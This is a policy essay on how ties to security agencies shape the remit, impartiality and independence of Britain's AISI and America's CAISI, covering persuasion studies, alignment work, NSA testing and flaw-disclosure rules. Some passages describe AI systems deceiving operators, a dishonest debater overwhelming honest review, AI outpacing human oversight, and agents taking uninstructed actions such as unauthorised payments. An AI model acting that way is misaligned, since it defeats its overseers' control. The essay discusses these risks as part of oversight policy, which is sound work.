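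## How security ties change the scope of safety work

Ties to the security services could also affect which risks an institute studies. When Britain renamed AISI in February 2025, critics thought the government was abandoning harms such as bias, while Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, insisted that the institute's work would not change. Both were partly wrong. AISI did drop bias, but it kept or took up several other subjects that have little to do with intelligence or defence. A change of parent department did not cause this shift, because AISI stayed in the science department, DSIT, until it moved to the Cabinet Office 17 months later.

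### Three versions of AISI's remit

In November 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave AISI a broad mission, to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. AISI was to work on privacy, discrimination, psychological harm and trust in institutions, as well as weapons and loss of control. The department suggested that AISI might develop tools to find bias in training data, and said it would build on the work of the Ada Lovelace Institute, among others. It mentioned defence and national security experts in one sentence, at the end of the list of partners. The department expected AISI to cover more subjects as it grew.

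The founding document also defined "AI security" as protecting AI systems from attackers, and "AI safety" as preventing any kind of harm from AI, including psychological and social harm. By those definitions, testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon is safety work, and so is most of what the AI Security Institute does today, which makes the later change of name look odd.

In his letter to Parliament in February 2025, Kyle used "security" more loosely, applying it to fraud and child sexual abuse as well as to chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. He wrote that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and claimed, without offering evidence, that this matched what the public expected of such an institute. Bias had been one of AISI's founding priorities, but freedom of speech had not, so leaving out freedom of speech changed little.

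The AI Security Institute (AISI) set out its subjects again in May 2025 in *Our Research Agenda*, which its website still presented as its latest agenda in June 2026. The document lists six areas of risk. Four are cyber misuse, science that could help make weapons, crime, and AI systems that act on their own. The other two are "human influence" and "societal resilience". AISI described societal resilience as a new activity for 2025 that would cover people's overreliance on AI, danger to health from unreliable answers, and economic instability from changes in the job market. The human influence team planned to study emotional bonds with chatbots, and whether people who take a model's advice on their health or relationships end up better off.

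| Subject | November 2023 | February 2025 | Agenda still current in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Planned | Dropped | Absent |
| Privacy | Planned | Not mentioned | No area of its own |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Planned | Not mentioned | A research area |
| Jobs and the economy | Not an early priority | Not mentioned | Part of a new research area |
| Crime | Mainly cybercrime | A new team | A research area |
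| Weapons and cyberattacks | Planned | Main focus | Two research areas |
| Loss of control | Planned | A risk for the future | A research area, plus work on solutions |

### Who looks after bias now

Kyle wrote that his department was dealing with bias. He mentioned the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which means checking that organisations are adopting AI responsibly. As he described them, neither involved testing frontier models before release, so neither replaced the work AISI had planned.

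When the government abolished DSIT, it moved AI regulation and research funding to the business department, and online safety and misinformation to the culture department, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*. The government does not appear to have said whether either department, or the Cabinet Office, is responsible for bias in frontier models.

Members of Parliament have paid little attention to this gap. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, such as the lack of a legal right to test models and the lack of a power to halt a dangerous release. None of the ten is specifically about bias, although the committee also wants a framework of digital rights, which might cover it.

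### What AISI has published

The AI Security Institute's blog gives a rough picture of how its work changed. The table classifies the posts based on their titles and summaries. The first two columns cover the year before and the year after 14 February 2025, when Kyle announced the new name, and the third continues from the end of the second to late October 2026.

| Main subject of the post | Year before renaming | Year after renaming | 14 February to 26 October 2026 |
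|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other effects on people and society | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Loss of control, alignment and safety cases | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| Cyberattack and defence | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Crime | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Biology and chemistry | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Testing methods, tools and general evaluations | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| News, partnerships and other | 8 | 8 | 6 |
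| Total | 23 | 33 | 39 |

The first row shows that AISI published no blog post about bias in the year before the renaming either, so the plan the government cancelled had produced little in public. The AI Security Institute's list of research publications also has no subject label for bias. Birtwistle's complaint that nobody would study these harms still stands, but it applies to the institute both before and after the renaming.

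Work on people and society more than doubled in the year after the renaming, from a very low base. The five posts included a study of voters who used chatbots to look up political information. They also included a pilot study with the government's new Future of Work Unit, which measured how much AI speeds up common office tasks. Birtwistle thought jobs were one of the subjects the government had left out, but the pilot measured workers' productivity rather than what happens to those who lose their jobs.

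These counts are rough. Several posts have no date, so their year is inferred from their place in the list, and other people might sort some posts differently. Each post also counts the same, whether it reports a week's work or two years' work. More seriously, the blog shows only what AISI chooses to publish. AISI's agenda omits all details of its work on dangerous science because they are sensitive, so the table probably overstates the wider subjects' share of AISI's work.

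### The persuasion studies

AISI's work on political persuasion is the best evidence that it kept studying AI's effects on society after its turn toward security. Five months after the renaming, its researchers and several university colleagues published *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which they believed was the largest study of AI persuasion so far. They ran three experiments with 76,977 participants in Britain. Each participant rated some political statements from 0 to 100, discussed one issue with a chatbot for up to ten turns, and then rated the statements again. The researchers used 19 models and 707 issues, told the models which side to argue, and compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

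The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points. Talking to a model changed people's minds 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message from the same model. Among participants who were contacted again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that model size and personal information about voters add less to AI persuasion than people worried about propaganda often expect. Using ten times more computing power in training made a model about 1.6 points more persuasive, and giving it personal information added only 0.4. It helped more to have a second model pick, from at least a dozen possible replies, the one most likely to persuade. This method raised a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger commercial model.

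Models were most persuasive when told to provide information, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told simply to be as persuasive as possible. But the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The participants were paid to take part, so the effect may be smaller on voters who can ignore a chatbot.

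At least part of this work took place under the new name, because the third experiment used a version of GPT-4o dated 27 March 2025. AISI continued the work in a later series of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). These set models against skilled persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the models still moved opinions by 4.6 points more. The gap closed only when the researchers coached the debaters and made the model write as slowly and briefly as a person. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

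A sceptic could reply that research on persuasion survived because it is easy to present as a security problem, and there is some truth in this. The 2025 paper warns that people who want to stir up unrest in a rival country could turn small models into skilled persuaders, a threat GCHQ would recognise. A model that gives worse advice to women is much harder to describe in those terms. If so, the new remit still allowed social research, but a subject's survival depended partly on whether somebody could call it a threat.

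### Alignment and the letter to the prime minister

Alignment research is harder to explain as work done for the security services. It aims to build AI systems that do not attempt harmful acts, and the intelligence agencies have no special knowledge of it. *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, a May 2025 post from the AI Security Institute, describes how the team's researchers sketch the argument needed to show that a very capable system is safe. They then try to turn each gap in the argument into a well-defined problem that specialists in an existing field, such as theoretical computer science, can work on.

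One example involves debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges. It could help people supervise systems whose work is too complicated to check directly. But a dishonest system can quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest one would take impractically long to refute it. AISI wants mathematicians and computer scientists to find debate rules that prevent this.

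AISI also pays outsiders to work on such problems. In February 2026 its grant programme, the Alignment Project, announced its first 60 projects, and new partners brought the total funding to £27 million. The renaming is visible mostly in the programme's language, and researchers could have proposed much the same projects to an institute with "safety" in its name. In *Our priority research areas*, for example, AISI asks applicants how to stop AI systems from doing things "that pose risks to our collective security".

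On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about AI systems that develop their own successors. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could improve faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

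The directors drew on three years of AISI's research and on figures from developers. The business site Inc. Russia summarised several of these figures. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26% of the company's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher directed AI agents that did nearly six working days' worth of work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. As far as AISI knew, neither company's models were doing the whole job alone.

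Even partial automation of AI research carries this danger. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and a mistake those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Outsiders may learn of the mistake late, because companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. AISI promised draft voluntary standards within weeks on monitoring models, being open about automated research and managing the risks.

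The directors acknowledged that a shortage of computing power or new training data could slow progress, and that many of the figures were the companies' own estimates. The forecast may therefore be wrong, but it is still good evidence about AISI's scope, because the danger it describes could arise without a hostile state or a criminal. An institute that had come to care only about its security partners' enemies would be unlikely to have made this its message to the prime minister. The letter does not rebut Birtwistle's criticism, though, because he never accused the government of neglecting extreme risks.

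### The American order and the October practices

The scheme under President Trump's June 2026 order covers only models' hacking skill, so it is much narrower than AISI's agenda. A model that could help a novice grow a dangerous virus, or that regularly deceived its operators, would not count as a covered frontier model if it were bad at breaking into computers. President Biden's 2024 memorandum had required CAISI to test for all these risks and others.

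The narrow scope suits the NSA's expertise, and CAISI can still test for biological and chemical risks. But the order gives only one risk a formal threshold and a senior official to apply it, so the others may get less attention. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the White House to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety as well as to cyber threats, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Rounds chairs a subcommittee on cyber security, so the concern is not limited to critics of the security services.

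That same month, the NSA addressed risks from AI agents themselves, not only hacking by outsiders. On 16 October, it joined NIST and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. The practices cover how to prepare for an agent that acts without instruction, how to notice and stop it, how to recover, and whom to tell. According to the National Law Review, the agencies defined a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits their operator has set.

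A control incident differs from an ordinary cyber security incident in that the AI system causes the problem, rather than someone attacking a computer system. The agencies excluded cases in which an attacker has tricked or tampered with the agent, because they treat the agent's actions in those cases as instructed. Their examples include agents that make unauthorised payments or misuse physical equipment. The guidance, which a signals intelligence agency helped to write, covers what is effectively loss of control, though it does not use that term.

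The October practices weaken but do not refute the claim that security agencies can see AI only as a weapon that others might use. The agencies published them after AI agents had broken into real organisations during tests, when loss of control had started to look a lot like hacking. The NSA has not announced that it will test models for a tendency to act without instruction, and publishing advice takes far less effort than adding such a test to its benchmark would. The practices also do not cover bias, privacy or persuasion.

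### Ministers, partners and the technology

At least three things could have changed what these institutes study: ministers' priorities, the interests of security partners, and the technology itself. Each would have left different evidence, though critics of the shift toward security tend to treat them as a single cause.

Ministers' priorities best explain why the institute dropped research on bias. Kyle announced the decision himself, and he did not suggest in his letter that bias had become less common or that GCHQ had objected to research on it. GCHQ had no obvious reason to object. The scope narrowed inside a civilian department, as it had at NIST under Biden.

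The security partners seem to have had more influence on how AISI studies a risk than on which risks it studies. According to AISI's agenda, the NCSC and others help it work out which cyberattacks AI might make possible. AISI and the NCSC have also examined whether the rules security researchers follow when reporting software flaws could work for flaws in a model's safeguards. But AISI chooses its subjects partly by whether they threaten national security, and the national security community advises it on this. The partners may therefore also influence which risks AISI studies, and outsiders would not necessarily see this influence.

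AISI published no posts about cyberattack in the year after it was renamed, then nine between February and October 2026, as models became much better at hacking. This timing suggests that the models' improvement, rather than the partners' use of the renaming to shift AISI towards cyber security, was the main reason for this part of the change, though unpublished work could have followed a different pattern.

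An institute with no security ties would probably also have moved staff towards cyber and self-replication risks, because AISI's tests showed models quickly improving at the relevant skills. With a fixed budget, it would have had to take those staff from other work. Models' success at apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that their success in tests of the skills needed to copy themselves across the internet rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, though AISI did not think they could do this in the real world yet.

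AISI could help to settle the question by publishing how many people worked on each subject before and after February 2025. If it moved social researchers to cyber work within weeks of Kyle's announcement, ministers or their security advisers were probably responsible, but if it did so only in 2026, the technology probably was. The same figures would help to judge the effect of AISI's move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. None of the 12 posts on its blog between then and late October was mainly about people and society, but three months is too short to show whether AISI has changed direction or is just between projects.

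## Whether an agency that exploits software flaws can be a fair tester

An institute can study the right risks and still reach a biased verdict if its parent agency can use what the tests find. GCHQ and the NSA break into foreign computers, often through flaws in software that British and American citizens also use. GCHQ and the NCSC acknowledged in 2018 that they do not disclose every flaw they find, because they sometimes judge that secrecy better serves national security. An agency whose only task was protection would want nearly every flaw fixed.

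AI adds a second conflict of interest, because the agency may want early use of a model that a safety body would prefer the developer to hold back.

### One test result and four missions

Suppose a government tests an unreleased AI model, and in a week the model finds 40 unknown flaws in a popular web browser and writes working attacks for ten of them. These invented numbers are modest by current standards. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* dates the first unknown flaw found by an AI model to 2024. Through most of 2025, people reported such finds in single or double digits. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found over 500, and Mythos soon passed that total.

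| Mission | What to do with the 40 flaws | What to do with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering intelligence | Keep the few that open foreign targets' computers | Get it at once, and prefer that rivals wait |
| Protecting military and classified systems | Protect those systems first, then tell the browser's maker | Use it to search the government's own networks for flaws |
| Protecting the public | Tell the maker about all 40, and warn users once a fix is ready | Get it to banks, hospitals and other defenders before attackers have something similar |
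| Judging the model's safety | Treat them as evidence of what the model can do, and see that the maker hears of them | Tell the developer and ministers how dangerous it is, and perhaps advise a delay |

The NSA has the first two missions and, since June 2026, part of the fourth. GCHQ has the first three and carries out the third through the NCSC. AISI has mainly the fourth.

The missions clash most over the ten flaws with working attacks, which are the most useful for spying and the most dangerous to leave unfixed. The NSA, for example, had reportedly kept a flaw in Windows secret for years when somebody stole the agency's attack code and published it. In May 2017 attackers used the code in WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world, including those of many English hospitals. Western governments blamed North Korea. Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier, but many organisations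 had not installed it.

Better models may weaken the case for keeping flaws secret. A hidden flaw is valuable only while nobody else finds it, and it won't stay hidden for long if criminals can rent a model that finds it too. But the agency's advantage is greatest in the weeks when it has a new model and others do not, which is the period the NSA's testing scheme covers.

### The NSA's lead over civilian computers, 1984 to 1987

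Congress has already considered whether the NSA should set security rules for civilians. On 17 September 1984 the Reagan administration issued National Security Decision Directive 145, on the security of government computers and telecommunications. It covered classified information and "other sensitive information", a category with no clear limits. *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (Socolar, 1987), GAO testimony to a House subcommittee, explains that the directive made the NSA's director "national manager", with authority to review and approve all standards, techniques and equipment.

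According to an internal NSA memo, the agency "engineered" the directive, which took the National Bureau of Standards, NIST's predecessor, out of the work. The memo appears in *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a collection of documents from EPIC, an American privacy group.

Still, the NSA had a respectable case, which the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) records along with the objections. A GAO survey of 25 civilian computer systems had found that only five had physical, technical and administrative safeguards. General William Odom, the NSA's director, and Donald Latham, the defence official who chaired the committee set up under the directive, argued that the NSA was already doing the job and that the bureau would only duplicate its work. A manufacturer of encryption devices found the NSA more methodical than the bureau, whose approach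 he called laissez-faire.

Most of the opposition was about secrecy and the NSA's reach. Representative Jack Brooks complained that the agency had "a propensity and a tendency to classify everything". In October 1986 the national security adviser, John Poindexter, added to these concerns when he defined sensitive information so broadly that, in the view of the bureau's deputy director, it covered any data worth spending money on. Database companies feared for their business, and engineers feared for the exchange of scientific results. A lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union warned that citizens could not overturn the NSA's decisions. Socolar found the degree of military control over civilian information "worrisome". Poindexter's successor withdrew the definition in March 1987.

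Only one complaint came close to raising the conflict between spying and protection. Banks secured electronic payments with the Data Encryption Standard, which the bureau had issued, and the NSA had announced that it would not recertify the standard after 1988. A manager at BankAmerica told the committee that the announcement had slowed the spread of secure payments. Because the NSA reads other people's messages, it might well have preferred banks to use something it controlled, but it also had an honest reason to want the standard replaced, since it was ten years old and used a short key.

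The Computer Security Act of 1987 made the National Bureau of Standards responsible for unclassified federal systems and left classified ones to the NSA. The bureau had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines, but only where it judged them suitable for civilian needs. The NSA also got a seat on an advisory board and the right to comment on other agencies' security plans. An industry lobbyist called the law "a tremendous step forward" (quoted in Agres, 1988, *Law Sets Up Nonmilitary Data Rules*).

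In 1989 the bureau, by then called NIST, signed an agreement with the NSA that EPIC describes as an attempt to give the agency power over civilian computer security after all. A classified presidential directive later helped to settle which agency did what, according to the Computer Systems Laboratory Bulletin's *Computer Security Roles of NIST and NSA* (1991).

Under the 1987 settlement, the civilian body decides and the agency advises, which is close to what supporters of a civilian institute with formal security ties want for AI. The weak point, which Socolar had foreseen, was that the bureau would need far more expertise of its own to do the job properly. The bureau's deputy director agreed that the NSA had skills the bureau was unlikely ever to acquire.

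### A standard with a suspected back door

In 2006 NIST published a standard for generating random numbers, which computers use to make encryption keys. Anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys and read the messages they protect. *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG* (Kelsey, 2014), a presentation by a NIST cryptographer, confirms that the NSA provided one of the standard's methods, Dual_EC_DRBG.

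The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Mathematicians have a rule for adding such points together, so they can also multiply a point by a whole number by adding it to itself repeatedly. Multiplying is easy. Working backwards, from two points to the number that connects them, is thought to be practically impossible. In simplified form, the generator keeps a secret number *s* and repeats two steps:

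1. It multiplies Q by *s* and gives out most of the digits of the result's x-coordinate. These are the "random" numbers.
2. It multiplies P by *s* and takes the x-coordinate of that result as its new secret number.

Suppose somebody knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. From one output, they can find the point *s*Q by trying the 65,000 or so possibilities for the missing digits. Multiplying that point by *d* gives them the generator's next secret number, since *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P. They can then predict all of the generator's later output.

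Whoever picked P and Q could have picked *d* first. The standard did not explain where the points came from, and two Microsoft researchers publicly pointed out the danger in 2007. Outsiders can't calculate *d*, so they could show that a back door was possible but not that anyone knew *d*.

The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, on the cr.yp.to blog (2014), cites two other warnings, independent studies from early 2006 that found the generator's output was not random enough. NIST still kept it in the standard for years. In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, and suspicion fell on this standard. NIST then told people to stop using the generator.

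NIST asked its outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to investigate, and they recruited seven experts from universities, companies and a standards organisation. In *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), the committee blamed "several shortcomings and procedural weaknesses" for the method's inclusion. It wanted NIST to hire more cryptographers, open up its process and use public competitions where it could. It also wrote that NIST could ask for the NSA's advice but had to be able to reject it, and should seek changes to the rules on consulting the NSA where they got in the way.

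The experts' instructions excluded the NSA's processes from the review, and NIST had not carried out a formal internal investigation. The review therefore explains how NIST let the method through, but not why the NSA offered it. Bernstein calls the NSA's conduct deliberate sabotage, and many cryptographers agree. The NSA has never admitted to a back door, though its research director wrote in 2015 that its failure to drop support for the method was regrettable.

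NIST (2014) reports that it removed Dual_EC_DRBG from the draft of its revised standard, began an internal review of its other cryptographic publications and reorganised how it develops new ones. It kept its ties with the NSA. When NIST announced the review's findings, it noted that a 2002 law requires it to consult other agencies, including the NSA, to avoid conflicting standards.

It is hard to say how much harm the method did. Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013) found it in only 66 of 401 certified products that used the wider standard, and just six relied on it alone. But the security company RSA had made it the default in a widely used toolkit. Threatpost reported that Ron Rivest, one of the seven experts, thought the damage to users might be small and the damage to NIST's credibility "considerable". He may have been too optimistic about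 users, because a design that would have suited the NSA apparently ended up helping someone else. In 2015 the network company Juniper discovered that intruders had tampered with its firewalls, and researchers found that the intruders had replaced the point Q with their own.

The Dual_EC_DRBG episode raises problems for both sides of the argument about AI. NIST, CAISI's civilian parent, did not prevent it and published the standard under its own name, so critics of the NSA cannot assume that CAISI would do better with classified advice it cannot check. But outside cryptographers found the problem because the method was public, and they cannot examine the NSA's benchmark for covered frontier models in the same way because it is classified.

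A spy agency is probably less tempted to slant a verdict on an AI model than to put a back door in a standard. A back door can give it years of access to other people's messages, while a slanted verdict on one model would be worth much less. The slanted verdict would also be easier to catch, because private evaluators and foreign institutes can usually test the model themselves within weeks of its release. However, a verdict that delays a model would take effect before anyone could contradict it.

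### Rules for keeping or disclosing a flaw

Defenders of the agencies can reply that this conflict is old and that governments have rules for it. The United States published its Vulnerabilities Equities Process on 15 November 2017, and Britain followed about a year later, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process*. An "equity" is an agency's stake in a flaw, though in Britain the word can also mean the flaw itself.

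In outline, the American process runs as follows:

1. An agency that finds a flaw nobody has made public reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. The secretariat alerts the other agencies, which have five working days to say whether the flaw matters to them. They include the commerce, treasury and homeland security departments as well as the spies.
3. Specialists from the agencies concerned discuss whether to tell the software's maker. They weigh how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and what intelligence it could yield.
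4. A board of officials from these agencies decides, by majority vote if it has to. An agency that loses can appeal within the White House.
5. The government normally tells the maker within seven working days of a decision to disclose. If it keeps the flaw, the board looks at it again each year.

This gives the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, a vote, but almost everything about the process depends on the president's goodwill. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quotes a critic named Wilson as saying "This is policy not law," and reports that a group of senators had proposed a bill to write the process into law. Congress later required only a yearly report. The first public figures, for 2023, showed that the government had disclosed 39 flaws but not how many it had kept secret, so outsiders could not judge the process from them. The NSA had earlier said that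 it disclosed 91% of the flaws it found, but not how long it had used them first.

The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* describes three levels in GCHQ's process for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw. The report comes from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), the judge-led body that inspects the use of surveillance powers. A technical panel of specialists from the intelligence agencies looks at the flaw first. An Equity Board, usually chaired by someone from the NCSC, brings in other departments when it needs them. An oversight committee above the board, under the NCSC's chief executive, checks that the system works and can take the hardest cases. According to IPCO's *The Equities Process*, officials start from the position that disclosure is in the national interest, and they keep a flaw secret only if there is "a clear and overriding national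 security benefit".

Putting the NCSC's head in charge formally gives the protective side more power, but the NCSC is part of GCHQ. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, objected in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* that nearly all the decision-makers seemed to come from the intelligence community. Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, defended this arrangement in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*. He argued that if the NCSC left GCHQ, the spies would keep looking for flaws, but the NCSC would see fewer of them and have less say over what happened to them. This is perhaps the strongest argument for keeping the two missions together, and it also applies to AI. If the NSA is going to use frontier models to hunt for flaws anyway, a tester with no link to the agency may never learn what they found.

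Britain also has outsiders inspect GCHQ's process for handling software flaws. Inspectors from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) visited GCHQ twice in 2019 and watched a meeting of the Equity Board. IPCO saw evidence of careful decisions about individual flaws, but questioned how far GCHQ was assessing the combined risk of those decisions. It also asked GCHQ to consider how ministers could supervise the process better. The inspections began at the request of GCHQ's director, and regulations gave them a legal basis only in December 2022. The public can read the inspectors' general conclusions, but not the list of flaws.

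AI makes IPCO's worry about the total more serious. Both governments designed their procedures for a time when skilled people found flaws slowly, one at a time. If a model finds 10,000, officials can't meet about each one, and even if they disclose 99%, they will still keep 100. Each decision to keep a flaw might look reasonable on its own. Officials would presumably have to sort flaws in batches, with a firm rule that they disclose any they don't have time to discuss.

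A civilian institute may still be subject to these procedures. IPCO describes the British process as covering flaws that analysts find at GCHQ "or elsewhere within government", which could include AISI. The American rules appear to exempt flaws that security researchers intend to disclose quickly, so CAISI could probably report anything it found in an open test directly to the software's maker. AISI does not seem to have published what it does with new flaws found in its tests.

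Neither process covers the second conflict. Officials have a procedure for deciding whether to keep a browser flaw secret, but no comparable procedure for deciding whether the model that found it is safe to release when their own analysts are waiting to use it.

### Memorandum 11 and the NSA's two roles

The second conflict sharpened on 5 June 2026, when President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. Three days earlier, he had put the NSA's director in charge of labelling covered frontier models. The memorandum ordered the security agencies to adopt such models as fast as they can and to rewrite their buying procedures within 120 days to close the "capability gap" between what the public can use and what their own staff have.

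The NSA's director must form partnerships with willing developers to protect their models, submit standard methods for testing the AI systems that security agencies use, and help set up exchanges through which the agencies share models and data. The partnerships may involve sharing intelligence on threats, vetting staff and attacking the models together to find weaknesses. The section on partnerships names the defence and energy secretaries and the director of national intelligence, but not CAISI, as Hindustan Times also noted.

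The executive order also required the NSA, the Treasury, CISA and the national cyber director's office to create a clearinghouse for information on AI-related vulnerabilities and threats, according to the Congressional Research Service. The clearinghouse should help defenders, because software makers can learn of a flaw through it before attackers find it. But it could also regularly supply new flaws to an agency that exploits them. There seems to be no public information on whether the NSA may use what it learns there for spying.

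The documents show that one official must both speed up his agency's use of frontier models and judge how dangerous those models are. They do not show that this dual role has affected any judgement, but the benchmark and the reviews are secret, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence for either side.

The phrase about the capability gap shows how a bias might arise without anyone acting in bad faith. The memorandum proposes only that the government close the gap by buying models faster. But making the public wait longer for new models would also close it, so when an NSA official sincerely thinks a model is dangerous, the cautious choice also benefits the agency.

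Memorandum 11 contains some protections. Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable and controllable, and the president's science adviser and the national cyber director review the NSA's testing methods before any publication. Both reviewers are outside the NSA, though they work for the same president. The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but it allows temporary exceptions for testing. The government can therefore keep testing the models of a company it has mostly stopped buying from, which matters after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

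Critics have concentrated on how the agencies will use AI themselves. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that the memorandum drops its predecessor's requirements for several layers of review before deployment. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that it pays only "lip service" to civil liberties. If the critics are right, the agencies will use models with fewer checks, but that is a different failing from misjudging a model that the public will use.

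The conflict existed before Trump's second term. Under President Biden's 2024 memorandum, the NSA was already testing models that it was allowed to buy, though its director did not yet have the final decision on a label.

The obvious remedy is to have the NSA supply evidence and let someone who does not want the model for spying decide. That could be the head of CISA, whom the NSA's director already has to consult, or CAISI. GCHQ's process partly does this by putting the head of its protective arm in charge. But a civilian decision-maker will face the same problem NIST had with Dual_EC_DRBG, and will need staff able to spot flaws in the NSA's advice.

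## Political control and the confidence of other countries

A civilian official who checks the NSA's advice for flaws must be able to keep the job even when the findings annoy the president. Placing testers in an intelligence agency might protect them from that pressure, because presidents need the agency's work and may hesitate to interfere with it, but spy agencies also work unusually closely with presidents. The best evidence comes from CAISI, which was part of the Commerce Department throughout 2026 and had a turbulent year.

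### CAISI's leadership in 2026

In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI, but he was out after four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. Transformer reported that the White House had removed Burns, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. On either account, he was replaced too early for his work as director to have been the reason.

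Fall resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always meant his appointment to be temporary and that it expected to announce a new director within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had led NIST for less than three weeks, also became CAISI's acting director. He still held both jobs in November.

On 4 October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate the government's work on AI. The other members Trump named were the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). None comes from the Commerce Department. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and its main task is to keep America ahead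 in AI.

Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and was a federal prosecutor in New York before he took over national intelligence earlier in 2026, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). He is not a career intelligence officer. He has called AI a "national security issue" and argued against pausing its development because other countries would continue.

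Eight days after Trump's announcement, The Information reported that the White House planned to bring in three senior CAISI officials, who would report to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed the report, adds that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited the two men to co-manage CAISI six months earlier. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials, reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

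### Political interference or more influence

According to the Associated Press, critics of the new arrangement fear that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry, while others think CAISI could gain prominence, and perhaps money, by working closer to the president. A White House official told The Information that the reason for the change was poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

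Some evidence supports the more hopeful view. CAISI had little say in the decision to pull Anthropic's newest models in June, but it seems to have had more influence over whether they could return. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had fixed the problem. CAISI and the NSA replied that the changes weren't good enough, and the company made more before the models returned on 1 July, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). CAISI's opinion can therefore count when senior officials ask for it. But the NSA gave the same opinion, so it is impossible to tell which of the two they were listening to.

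The money had not arrived by November. CAISI was still getting $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, not counting a temporary loan.

Both interpretations could be right. CAISI's staff might gain influence inside the government while the public learns even less about what they find, especially since Cairncross was among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. The most worrying detail is that the new reporting line is informal. A formal transfer would leave an order that Congress could ask to see, but an informal one makes it hard to establish whether anyone asked for a finding to be changed, or who did.

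### Would a security agency have been safer?

Being in a civilian department clearly did not protect CAISI. Advocates of placing institutes in security agencies could add that the commerce secretary himself invited White House officials to help run the centre, which the head of an intelligence agency might have been more reluctant to do.

But recent presidents have also intervened in security bodies. In April 2025 Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh, the NSA's director, after about 14 months in the job and without an official explanation. CISA, the cyber defence agency, has fared worse than CAISI in some ways. The administration cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, and CISA has had no Senate-confirmed head since Trump returned to office. The comparison is imperfect because CISA is a civilian agency, but few civilian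 agencies do work closer to national security.

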